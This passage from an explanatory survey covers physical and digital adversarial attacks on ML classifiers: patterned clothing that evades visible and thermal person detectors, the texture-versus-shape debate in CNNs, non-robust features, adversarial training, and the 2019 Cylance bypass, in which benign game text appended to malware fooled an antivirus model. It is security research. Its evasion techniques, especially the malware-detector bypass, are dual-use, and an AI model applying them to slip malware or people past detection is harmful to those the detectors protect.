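Several participants' phones also wouldn't unlock while they were wearing the paint. The researchers suggest that phones require a very close match because letting in a stranger is such a serious error. This strictness makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, since a smaller change to the face is enough to prevent a match. Dodging helps someone avoid a watchlist, though it is of little use to someone trying to unlock a phone.

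In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on a commercial face recognition camera. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths, showing a pattern calculated from three models other than the camera's. The best version stopped the camera from identifying them correctly in 56% of trials, compared with 24–28% for patterns from earlier methods. A blank screen or a random pattern didn't work, so covering part of the face wasn't enough. The attack was less reliable than the 2016 glasses, but it worked on a commercial product without access to its model.

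According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to avoid face recognition, flat printed accessories are also limited by liveness checks and work less well against commercial systems. Three-dimensional disguises have evaded several commercial products, but they cost more to make because they require 3D printing and must fit the wearer's face precisely.

### Sensors that respond to other properties

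A defender can add other kinds of sensors instead of improving the model that reads the camera image. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, which commonly combine cameras, LiDAR and radar. A camera records colour and texture but works poorly in the dark. LiDAR times the reflections of laser pulses to measure depth and build a three-dimensional map. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it works in fog and rain but gives only a coarse picture of shape. Some systems also use thermal cameras, which record heat.

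Suppose an alarm sounds whenever any one sensor's score reaches its threshold. With two sensors, the attacker needs a disguise z for which

s₁(z) < t₁ and s₂(z) < t₂

both hold. Every added sensor can rule out disguises that would have worked before. The conditions also interfere with each other, because a physical material has several properties at once. Printed ink changes the colour of a shirt but hardly affects the heat coming through it. Insulation hides heat but has a colour of its own, which may spoil the printed pattern. The Marine's fir tree hid his outline from a camera, but radar could still have registered something moving towards it.

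The same applies to decoys. Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, which may look convincing in a photograph but have no height. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone by itself. The War Zone reports that a good decoy would also have to imitate a real aircraft's signature and daily pattern of activity.

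Replacing one sensor with another helps defenders much less than adding a second. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing with insulating patches inside that appear as black squares to a thermal camera. The clothing hid its wearers from YOLOv9, a widely used detector, in 80% of indoor tests and 77% of outdoor ones. Heat alone is therefore not hard to disguise, but it is difficult to disguise heat and visible appearance at the same time.

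As with age checks, the benefit of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two. If either sensor can raise the alarm, their false alarms add up. Requiring both to agree would make false alarms rarer, but an attacker would have to fool only one sensor.

Many systems instead train a neural network to merge the data, a process called fusion. The network may then depend mainly on one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar, disturbing the data from one sensor at a time, for example by blurring the camera image. Moderate disturbances of the camera image caused severe errors, even though the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar data had much less effect, especially on object detection.

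Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' design, which relies heavily on the detailed camera image and filters the sparse radar data. Their results show that a second sensor adds little security if the model gives it too little weight to correct the first. They simulated the disturbances on recorded driving data, so the results don't show how easily someone could cause them on a road.

### One outfit against two cameras

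*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothes designed to defeat an ordinary camera and a thermal camera at the same time. Each spot on the clothes is either printed fabric, which can have any colour but lets body heat through, or aluminium film, which looks cold to a thermal camera but has a fixed colour. A program chose the materials and colours together so that the visible and thermal patterns wouldn't interfere with each other.

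A phone and a thermal camera filmed five volunteers wearing the clothes indoors and outdoors, from all angles and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. Three of the four systems tested merge the visible and thermal images at different stages. The fourth runs a separate detector on each.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Calculated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the images at the start | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
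| Merges them midway | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Merges the final results | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Separate, visible image | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Separate, thermal image | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The figures are the share of people that each detector missed, including those it would have missed in ordinary clothes. The random pattern had almost no effect, so the calculated pattern worked because of its arrangement, not its materials. On average, the detectors missed 71.0% of people wearing the calculated pattern, down from 99.6% in simulation. The 5,220 pairs of images came from 116 videos of the same five people, so the sample has little variety for its size.

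The separate detectors did better than the merged ones, and their advantage may be larger than it appears in the table. If an alarm from either detector is enough, both have to miss the wearer in the same pair of images for the wearer to escape detection. Zhu and colleagues give only the separate miss rates, 61.2% and 64.4%, so both detectors could have missed the wearer in as few as 25.6% of cases (61.2 + 64.4 − 100) or as many as 61.2%.

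The attack also relied on knowledge of the detectors. In simulation, a pattern designed for the system that merges images at the start fooled the system that merges final results only 11.2% of the time, and the separate detectors 1.0% of the time. But keeping the model secret would not have been a reliable defence, because a pattern designed for all four systems at once succeeded 76–99% of the time against four others that had not been used to design it.

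A person might notice clothes covered in bright print and metal film even if detectors don't. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes clothes that avoid this problem by looking plain black until a heating layer warms them above 30 °C. The outer layer then turns transparent and uncovers a pattern meant to fool both visible and infrared detectors. The wearer can reveal the pattern only when needed, but has to wear a heater.

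Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which specially designed objects misled a camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. They found few studies of attacks on combined sensors, so there is little evidence on how much harder each extra sensor makes an attack. For the defender, LiDAR and radar cost more than cameras, and merging the sensors' raw data takes precise calibration and a lot of computing power.

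A system can also treat disagreement between its sensors as a warning, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. If a thermal camera detects a person where the ordinary camera detects none, that person may be in disguise. But they may also be standing in the dark, so an alarm at every disagreement would produce many false alarms at night.

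## Texture, shape and invisible patterns in image classifiers

Printed glasses and patterned clothes can fool a network because it responds to patterns that people would ignore. Researchers have run experiments to find out which properties of an image these networks use. Some compare visible cues, such as an object's outline and surface texture, while others look for patterns too faint for a person to see.

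### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition. A CNN scans an image with small filters and combines their outputs layer by layer. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many researchers assumed that these networks recognised objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

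To check this, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface texture of another. One redrawn picture had a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, had labelled the original photograph a tabby cat with 71.1% confidence. It labelled the redrawn picture an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

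They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, such as cats, cars and bottles, and showed them to ten people for a fraction of a second each. The people and four networks had to choose one category per picture. The "shape bias" is the share of shape answers among all the answers that matched either cue:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture).

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
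| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In ordinary photographs, elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant, so training rewards a network for using it. Networks can do well on ImageNet using little besides texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain an object's outline. The correct class was among its top five answers for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network.

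They then redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The network's design had not changed, so its preference for texture must have come largely from the training data. However, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture, and then on ordinary ones alone, raised it to 76.7%.

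### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this account. They point out that the redrawn pictures carried over colours and bits of outline along with the texture. Style transfer also spread the texture across the background, so the images gave the networks more texture than shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

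Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They smoothed away fine detail to remove texture and converted pictures to greyscale to remove colour. They cut pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to break up an object's overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, the smaller parts of an object. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

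| | Texture smoothed | Overall shape broken | Local shape broken | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (trained on images and text) | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

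The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the pieces were shuffled on the 6 by 6 grid. Each piece kept its texture, so shuffling would have made little difference if the network had recognised objects by texture alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

There is strong evidence that local shape matters, but weaker evidence that it matters more than texture. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference may partly explain why shuffling reduced the networks' accuracy more than smoothing did. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces, which could themselves confuse a network.

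Which cue matters most also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. This might help explain why tyres on a bomber's wings could confuse a model that classifies aircraft in overhead images, though the study didn't test disguised aircraft.

### Why the two tests disagree

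A network can rely on texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify images correctly by shape alone. Suppose a network gives a class 2 points if the outline matches and 3 points if the surface matches. A cat with an elephant's skin scores 2 as a cat and 3 as an elephant, so the network always classifies it as an elephant and has a shape bias of zero. If the surface is smoothed away, the picture scores 2 as a cat and 0 as an elephant, and the network is always right. The first test alone would wrongly suggest that the network uses only texture.

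The two tests match the two ways of evading a classifier. Smoothing away a texture removes an object's own cues, while painting on elephant skin adds those of another class. The hypothetical network withstands the removal of cues but is fooled by added ones. Similarly, the ransomware in the earlier example could evade detection only by adding harmless strings. A network that does well in Burgert and colleagues' test may therefore still be easy to fool with another class's texture.

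Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original pictures. People often disagreed about which texture they were seeing, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When CNNs could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the correct texture in 21% of cases and the correct shape in 4%. Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how low these numbers are. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

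Kim and colleagues made a new set of 6,000 images that each show either a shape or a texture clearly. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images, which is almost even, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. But Kim and colleagues had picked ten classes that are easy to recognise by shape and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, so the even result may partly reflect that choice. Together, the studies suggest that older CNNs used both cues and that the original experiment overstated their preference for texture.

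### Models trained on images and text

Vision-language models learn from images and text. CLIP, one of the best known, learned to match images with their captions, and it came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' test. Kim and colleagues tested three models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. All three preferred shape on the new images, but only one had shown a statistically clear preference on the old ones.

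Training with text may be part of the reason some image models rely more on shape than texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, a 2026 study, compared ordinary image models with ones that had language guidance during training. On pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, the ordinary models mostly classified by texture, while the guided ones shifted markedly towards shape. But text can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues found the same reliance on shape in DINOv2, a large model that learned from images alone.

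A model that prefers shape can still use other cues that are easy to fake. For example, *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that when a written word conflicts with the colour of its ink, models tend to follow the word. Burgert and Kim and their colleagues also tested only the part of a model that processes images, so their results may not hold for chatbots built on such models.

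### Patterns too faint to see

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. With images, the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of these alterations change patterns that do predict the class, even though people can't see them. Another explanation is that the alterations exploit random flaws in what the network learned.

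Their definitions use two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all images and their labels. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the most harmful change δ from a set Δ of permitted small changes:

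E[min_{δ∈Δ} y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, suppose two features both have an average y·f(x) of 0.5, so they are equally useful in normal use. If small changes to the input can lower the first by at most 0.1, it still averages at least 0.4 under attack and is robust. If they can lower the second by 0.8, its average falls to −0.3 and it points to the wrong class.

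### Two altered datasets

Ilyas and colleagues tested the theory by altering the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They wanted one version in which only robust features predicted the label. They started with an adversarially trained network, which relied mostly on robust features. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the dog. They labelled the result "dog".

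The features that the robust network used now matched the label. Any other features came from the unrelated photograph, so they no longer predicted the label. As a control, the researchers built a second set the same way, using an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each set without attacks, then tested them on both unaltered and attacked photographs. The attack could change a picture by at most 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

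| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust features only | 85.4% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data gave an ordinary network some robustness, though far less than adversarial training did.

For the other version, Ilyas and colleagues changed each photograph slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled, because a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, a new network trained on the set still classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

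A harder version of the experiment always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. It had seen the label "cat" only on pictures of other things with a faint added pattern, but it recognised many real cats, so real cat photographs must contain that pattern too.

Networks trained for the same task tend to learn the same faint patterns, which helps explain why attacks often transfer from one network to another. For example, a phone pattern calculated from three face recognition models fooled a commercial camera.

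### Features or bugs?

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that some visible information had leaked into the set with random labels. A simple classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on that set. The same method scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, with the set that had consistent wrong labels. The 43.7% result from the consistently mislabeled set is therefore better evidence for the theory than the higher 63.3% from the randomly labeled one.

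Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calculated alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with these alterations, the resulting network classified only 2.5% of real photographs correctly. The alterations evidently contained no useful information about the class, so they exploited flaws in a single network.

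Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. As long as some do, fixing bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many adversarial examples exploit useful features and how many exploit bugs. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked how much the copies' outputs changed when they were given an adversarial example. If the outputs hardly changed, the example probably exploited a bug in the original network.

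When the attack could change each pixel by only 1 of 255 brightness levels, about 64% of successful examples were of this kind, compared with only 0.2% at 8 levels. Each explanation is right for some attacks, but an attacker who can change the image a little more mostly exploits patterns that other networks have also learned.

It's still unclear what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, which predict the class well but are easy to alter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training, not generally useful information. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods, three of which don't use labels. Robust features alone gave at least 79%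 of the accuracy that the full photographs gave with the same method, while non-robust features alone gave as little as 31%. This matters for theories of vision, but it doesn't help defend a classifier trained with labels, which can still learn these shortcuts.

### A traffic light on a bee

Some attacks use objects anyone can recognise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, wanted attacks that would show people what a network had learned. They adjusted the internal values of an image generator, a model that produces realistic pictures, instead of adjusting pixels directly. They searched for values that would generate a patch to make ResNet-50 choose a particular wrong class wherever the patch appeared. They also pushed the generator towards patches that looked like real things, but not like the wrong class.

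One patch, designed to make ResNet-50 misclassify bees as flies, contained coloured circles. This led Casper and colleagues to try a photograph of a traffic light, which also has coloured circles. The network classified a picture of a bee correctly with 55% confidence before they pasted in the traffic light, and as a fly with 97% confidence afterwards.

A person could make the second picture with scissors and glue. Calculating the patch required full access to the network, but the researchers no longer needed the patch once they had worked out which feature mattered. The coloured circles are a superficial feature because a traffic light has nothing to do with flies. The bee is a single successful example, so it doesn't show how often such guesses succeed.

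Pasting a picture of the target class into an image is a poor attack. When Casper and colleagues used resized photographs of the target class as patches, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. The calculated patches did much better, and some still worked after the researchers printed and photographed them.

Casper and colleagues compare their attacks with mimicry in nature. The mimic octopus copies the banded pattern of a sea snake but not its shape, and ResNet-50 classified a picture of the octopus as a sea snake. This mistake is consistent with a preference for texture, but it is only one picture. Predators may make the same mistake, since animals also rely on cues that other animals can fake.

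### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against small changes to images. It looks for network weights θ that solve

min_θ E[max_{δ∈Δ} L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here L is the loss, the same measure of error as in the attack with printed glasses, and E is the average over the training images. The set Δ may, for example, allow each pixel to change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

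The inner step, the maximum, attacks the current network. As with the glasses, a program adjusts the pixels over several rounds, here to raise the loss on a training image while keeping every change within the limit. The outer step, the minimum, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image, which keeps its true label. The two steps alternate throughout training.

Each new attack therefore targets the current network, whereas the spam filters and the age check were retrained on ready-made attacks. But the inner step is a search that can miss the most harmful change, so the method doesn't guarantee that the network is safe even within the limit.

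The search also requires a lot of computation. Ilyas and colleagues used seven rounds per image, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly even under attack. The standard test is AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as a set of attacks that work without adjustment. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defended networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from that leaderboard with undefended ones. The table gives the most robust network for each set of images.

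| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

These figures imply attack success rates of about 20%, 40% and 21%. That is far better than undefended networks, which get almost everything wrong under such attacks. But even the best defended networks fail on many images after changes that people would hardly notice. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted networks may do better.

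The last two columns make the loss of accuracy from the defence look larger than it is, because the best undefended networks often have newer designs or more training data. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the defended ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For a service that rarely faces attacks, the protection may not justify losing 8 points of accuracy on ordinary images.

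Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. According to Ilyas and colleagues' theory, this happens because the training stops the network from relying on non-robust features, which help it classify those images.

### Does a preference for shape help?

Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on redrawn pictures was more robust to noise and altered contrast but less robust to blur. These distortions aren't designed to fool a particular network. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that training on redrawn pictures may improve robustness whether or not the network relies more on shape than texture.

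Resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attack. For example, suppose a linear score adds up the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each weighted by +w or −w. If an attacker moves every number by ε in the most harmful direction, the score changes by 3,072·w·ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about √3,072·w·ε, or 55·w·ε. The attack is therefore about 55 times as effective as noise of the same size. Real networks aren't linear, but they also combine many small contributions, and they have to work out an object's outline from the same pixels.

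Kim and colleagues measured shape preference in 12 versions of ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training. On the old images, these networks preferred shape much more strongly than an ordinary ResNet-50 did, but on the new images there was no significant difference. This suggests that a network can become robust to small changes without preferring shape. The evidence is limited, though, because Kim and colleagues had expected no difference and treated the result as a sign that their new test worked.

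So there is no good reason to expect a preference for shape to protect a network against small, calculated changes, though it may still help against someone who paints elephant skin on a cat. Adversarial training, in turn, prepares a network only for the changes in Δ. A traffic light pasted onto a bee changes a small area by far more than 8 brightness levels, so a high score on RobustBench doesn't show that a network would withstand that attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with several limits on the size and spread of the changes, and found failures that a test with a single limit had missed.

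### Why so many defences have failed

Most attacks on images use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's loss. A defence can seem to work because it makes the gradient useless for finding changes that fool the classifier, even though those changes still exist. For example, if a program rounds the brightness of every pixel before passing the image to the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to change the pixels.

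An adaptive attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then check whether the result still works after rounding. If the defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017). They and Athalye later defeated defences that hid the gradient (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018).

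Researchers often test their own defences with existing attacks that were not designed to beat them. AutoAttack makes results easier to compare, but it is also a fixed set of attacks. A result may be unreliable if a black-box attack works better than a white-box one, because extra knowledge should never make an attacker weaker. *Auto-ART* automatically checks for a large gap between the two before accepting a result.

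The dataset of robust features is a recent example of a promising result that did not hold up under stronger tests. Ordinary training on it had seemed to make networks robust without the extra computation of attacking them at every step. Li and colleagues found that these networks had little robustness against AutoAttack, and called the earlier result a false sense of robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and let the attack change each pixel by up to 8 levels, accuracy fell to 2.0%. A network with adversarial training kept 61.6% under the same attack.

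Crawford and colleagues used a standard attack, not an adaptive one, and it allowed up to about 3.5 times as much total change as the original test. With a limit of 3 levels, much closer to the original test, the network still classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 83.2% after adversarial training. The robustness found in the original test was therefore real but weak. Crawford and colleagues explain that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so a network trained on them in the ordinary way can relearn the non-robust ones.

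## Harmless text added to Windows malware: the Cylance bypass of 2019

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, got most of the malware they tried past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product, by adding text from a popular video game to each file. BlackBerry had bought the product's maker, Cylance, earlier that year for $1.4 billion. The product's main selling point was a machine-learning model that needed retraining only about every six months, whereas traditional antivirus companies had to send out updates whenever new malware appeared. The bypass was an additive attack, like the one that used four harmless strings to hide invented ransomware, but it worked against a detector that protected real computers.

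### How the model scored a file

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Cylance's product scored files. The product measured thousands of properties of a program file, such as the number of sections, the date stamp and the text inside, and turned them into a list of 7,000 numbers. A neural network converted these to 256 numbers, then to another 256, and finally to a single score between −1000 (most malicious) and +1000 (most harmless).

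Many of the 7,000 numbers depended on text. The model came with a large list of known strings, and each match in the file changed some of the numbers. Skylight Cyber saw that text was much easier to change than other properties. Reducing the number of sections, for example, takes different work for every program, while anyone can add text to any file.

The researchers still had to find out which text the model treated as harmless. They got a clue from a second part of the product, a list of a few dozen program families that could override the score. The product compared a file's features x with the stored features c of each family by computing the distance

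d(x, c) = √[(x_1 − c_1)² + (x_2 − c_2)² + … + (x_n − c_n)²],

and applied the override only if the distance was small. Making malware resemble a listed program this closely would have meant matching thousands of features, some of them very hard to change, so the researchers gave up on that idea. But one family on the list was a well-known online game. They guessed that Cylance had once retrained its model to stop it from flagging the game, and that the retraining had left the model with a preference for the game's text.

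They tested the guess on a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. Its score rose from −852 to +999 after they added the game's text. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the project took about a week, including the write-up.

### Text that never runs

A Windows program file begins with headers that specify which parts of the file Windows should load into memory and where the first instruction is. If an attacker adds text after the last of these parts, Windows doesn't load it and none of the program's instructions refer to it, so the program does what it did before.

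Cylance's model used static analysis, which examines a file without running it. It processed the added text along with the rest of the file and couldn't determine that the program never used it. A detector can't safely ignore the parts of a file that Windows doesn't load into memory, because some programs, such as installers, store data there and read it later, and malware can do the same. An attacker could also put the text in a part that Windows does load, since a program doesn't have to use everything in its memory.

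### How often the bypass worked

Published success rates for the bypass range from 50% to 100%, partly because they come from different tests. The 100% rate comes from a test of only ten samples, one for each entry on a list of the leading malware of May 2019.

Skylight Cyber also tested the bypass on 384 malicious files from online collections. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), about 84% passed with the text added once, and the average score rose from −920 to 630. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives "over 83%", probably the same result rounded differently. Adding the text several times raised the share to 88.54%, or 340 of the 384 files.

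Some of these files may have passed without any added text, which would make the attack look more effective than it was. If a pass meant a score of zero or more, at most 8% of the files could have done so, because the average score before text was added was −920 and no file can score below −1000.

The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that publishes notices about software flaws, put the bypass's success rate at "approximately 85%" in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The notice presents this as a reported figure, so it isn't independent confirmation of Skylight's results. It also cites Cylance's internal tests, in which 50% of attempts succeeded, but it doesn't describe the files or the added text, so the reason for the lower rate is unclear. The notice points out that even at 50%, an attacker needs little effort to find a version that passes.

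BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". Indeed, 44 of the 384 files failed to pass even with repeated text. The company also pointed to the product's other protections, such as controls on scripts and memory use. But Skylight's researchers had run altered malware on a virtual machine with the product active, and Vice reports that nothing stopped it.

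### A learned preference or a deliberate exemption

Accounts differ on the cause of the bias. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* attributes it to programmers who had exempted the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, writes that the company had evidently trained the product to ignore the game.

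Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, combined the two explanations. He told Vice that exempting some programs was understandable, but that the real mistake was giving those programs extra weight in the scoring. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, described a more ordinary learning error. He said the model had learned the attributes of good files, and "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

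The bypass more likely came from a preference the model had learned than from the exemption list. The exemption list worked by overriding a bad score, but the added text changed the score itself. The altered malware also differed from the game in many other features, so it was probably not close enough to trigger the override. Skylight Cyber later found that text from other games worked too, which is easier to explain if the model had learned to trust a broad range of text.

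The exemption may still be related to how the model scores games. If Cylance kept getting false alarms on games, it had a reason both to exempt them and to train the model to score them as harmless. But this is Skylight's guess, and Cylance has not published the training records that could confirm it.

### Why blocking the game's text wasn't enough

BlackBerry announced a three-part fix three days after Skylight's post. The company changed the software that reads files to detect tampering with features and keep it from affecting the score, changed the model to detect when certain features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

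This went further than blocking the game's text, a fix that Ashkenazy had told SearchSecurity an attacker would easily defeat. Suppose a piece of malware scores −900, an attacker needs to raise that to 0, and the model adds 2 points for each of 2,000 harmless strings. Any 450 of them are enough. If the company blocks the 450 that one attacker used, the next attacker still has 1,550 to choose from. A neural network doesn't add up points so simply, but the success with other games shows that more than one set of strings could raise a file's score in Cylance's model.

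Ashkenazy thought Cylance would have to choose its features differently, rely much less on text and retrain the model to fix the problem properly. He expected this to be difficult because the model's bias toward games had presumably been reducing false alarms, which might return without it. Permeh thought retraining wouldn't take long.

The company then asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to try Skylight's technique and some others on the updated product. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product detected every altered file, but doesn't say how many files were tested. A day later, Skylight said that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. SE Labs had tested the business edition, so both statements can be true.

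The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the particular strings from working and to make similar attacks harder to find. But it also judged that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from attacks on similar neural networks, such as those used for face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes tampering harder.

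In *Adversarial ML*, a company presentation, Cylance employees Slawinski and Fu (2019) give the example of a model that identifies an animal as a wolf because there is snow in the picture. They call such cues "snow features" and list certain strings, header information and file size as examples in program files. Their proposed defences include relying less on these features and training on altered files. Researchers have also built Android malware detectors in which harmless evidence can't offset malicious evidence. Both Skylight and CERT recommended backing up the model with other methods, which can include watching what a program does when it runs.

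### Harmless-looking imports in 2026

Static detectors for Windows still have this weakness. Windows provides functions for tasks such as opening a file or drawing a window, and each program file includes a list of imports, the functions it may use. Many detectors use this list as evidence of what the program does. But a program can list functions it doesn't use, so an attacker can add imports much as Skylight added text.

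Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues tested this on 3,799 Windows programs in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026). Of these, 678 were malware and the rest were harmless programs in five categories: office, development, multimedia, security and administration tools. The detector combined four models by a weighted vote and assigned each program to one of the six classes. Its only input was which of 2,713 functions the program imported.

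For each piece of malware, the attack picked the harmless category that the program most resembled. A neural network scored every function the program didn't import by how much adding it would help the malware pass as part of that category. The attack then added the highest-scoring functions and removed nothing. Dautartas and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which features the detector used and had similar training data, but didn't know the detector's weights.

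They compared this with adding the chosen category's most common imports and with adding random imports. The table shows the share of malware the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

| Imports added | Chosen by the network | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
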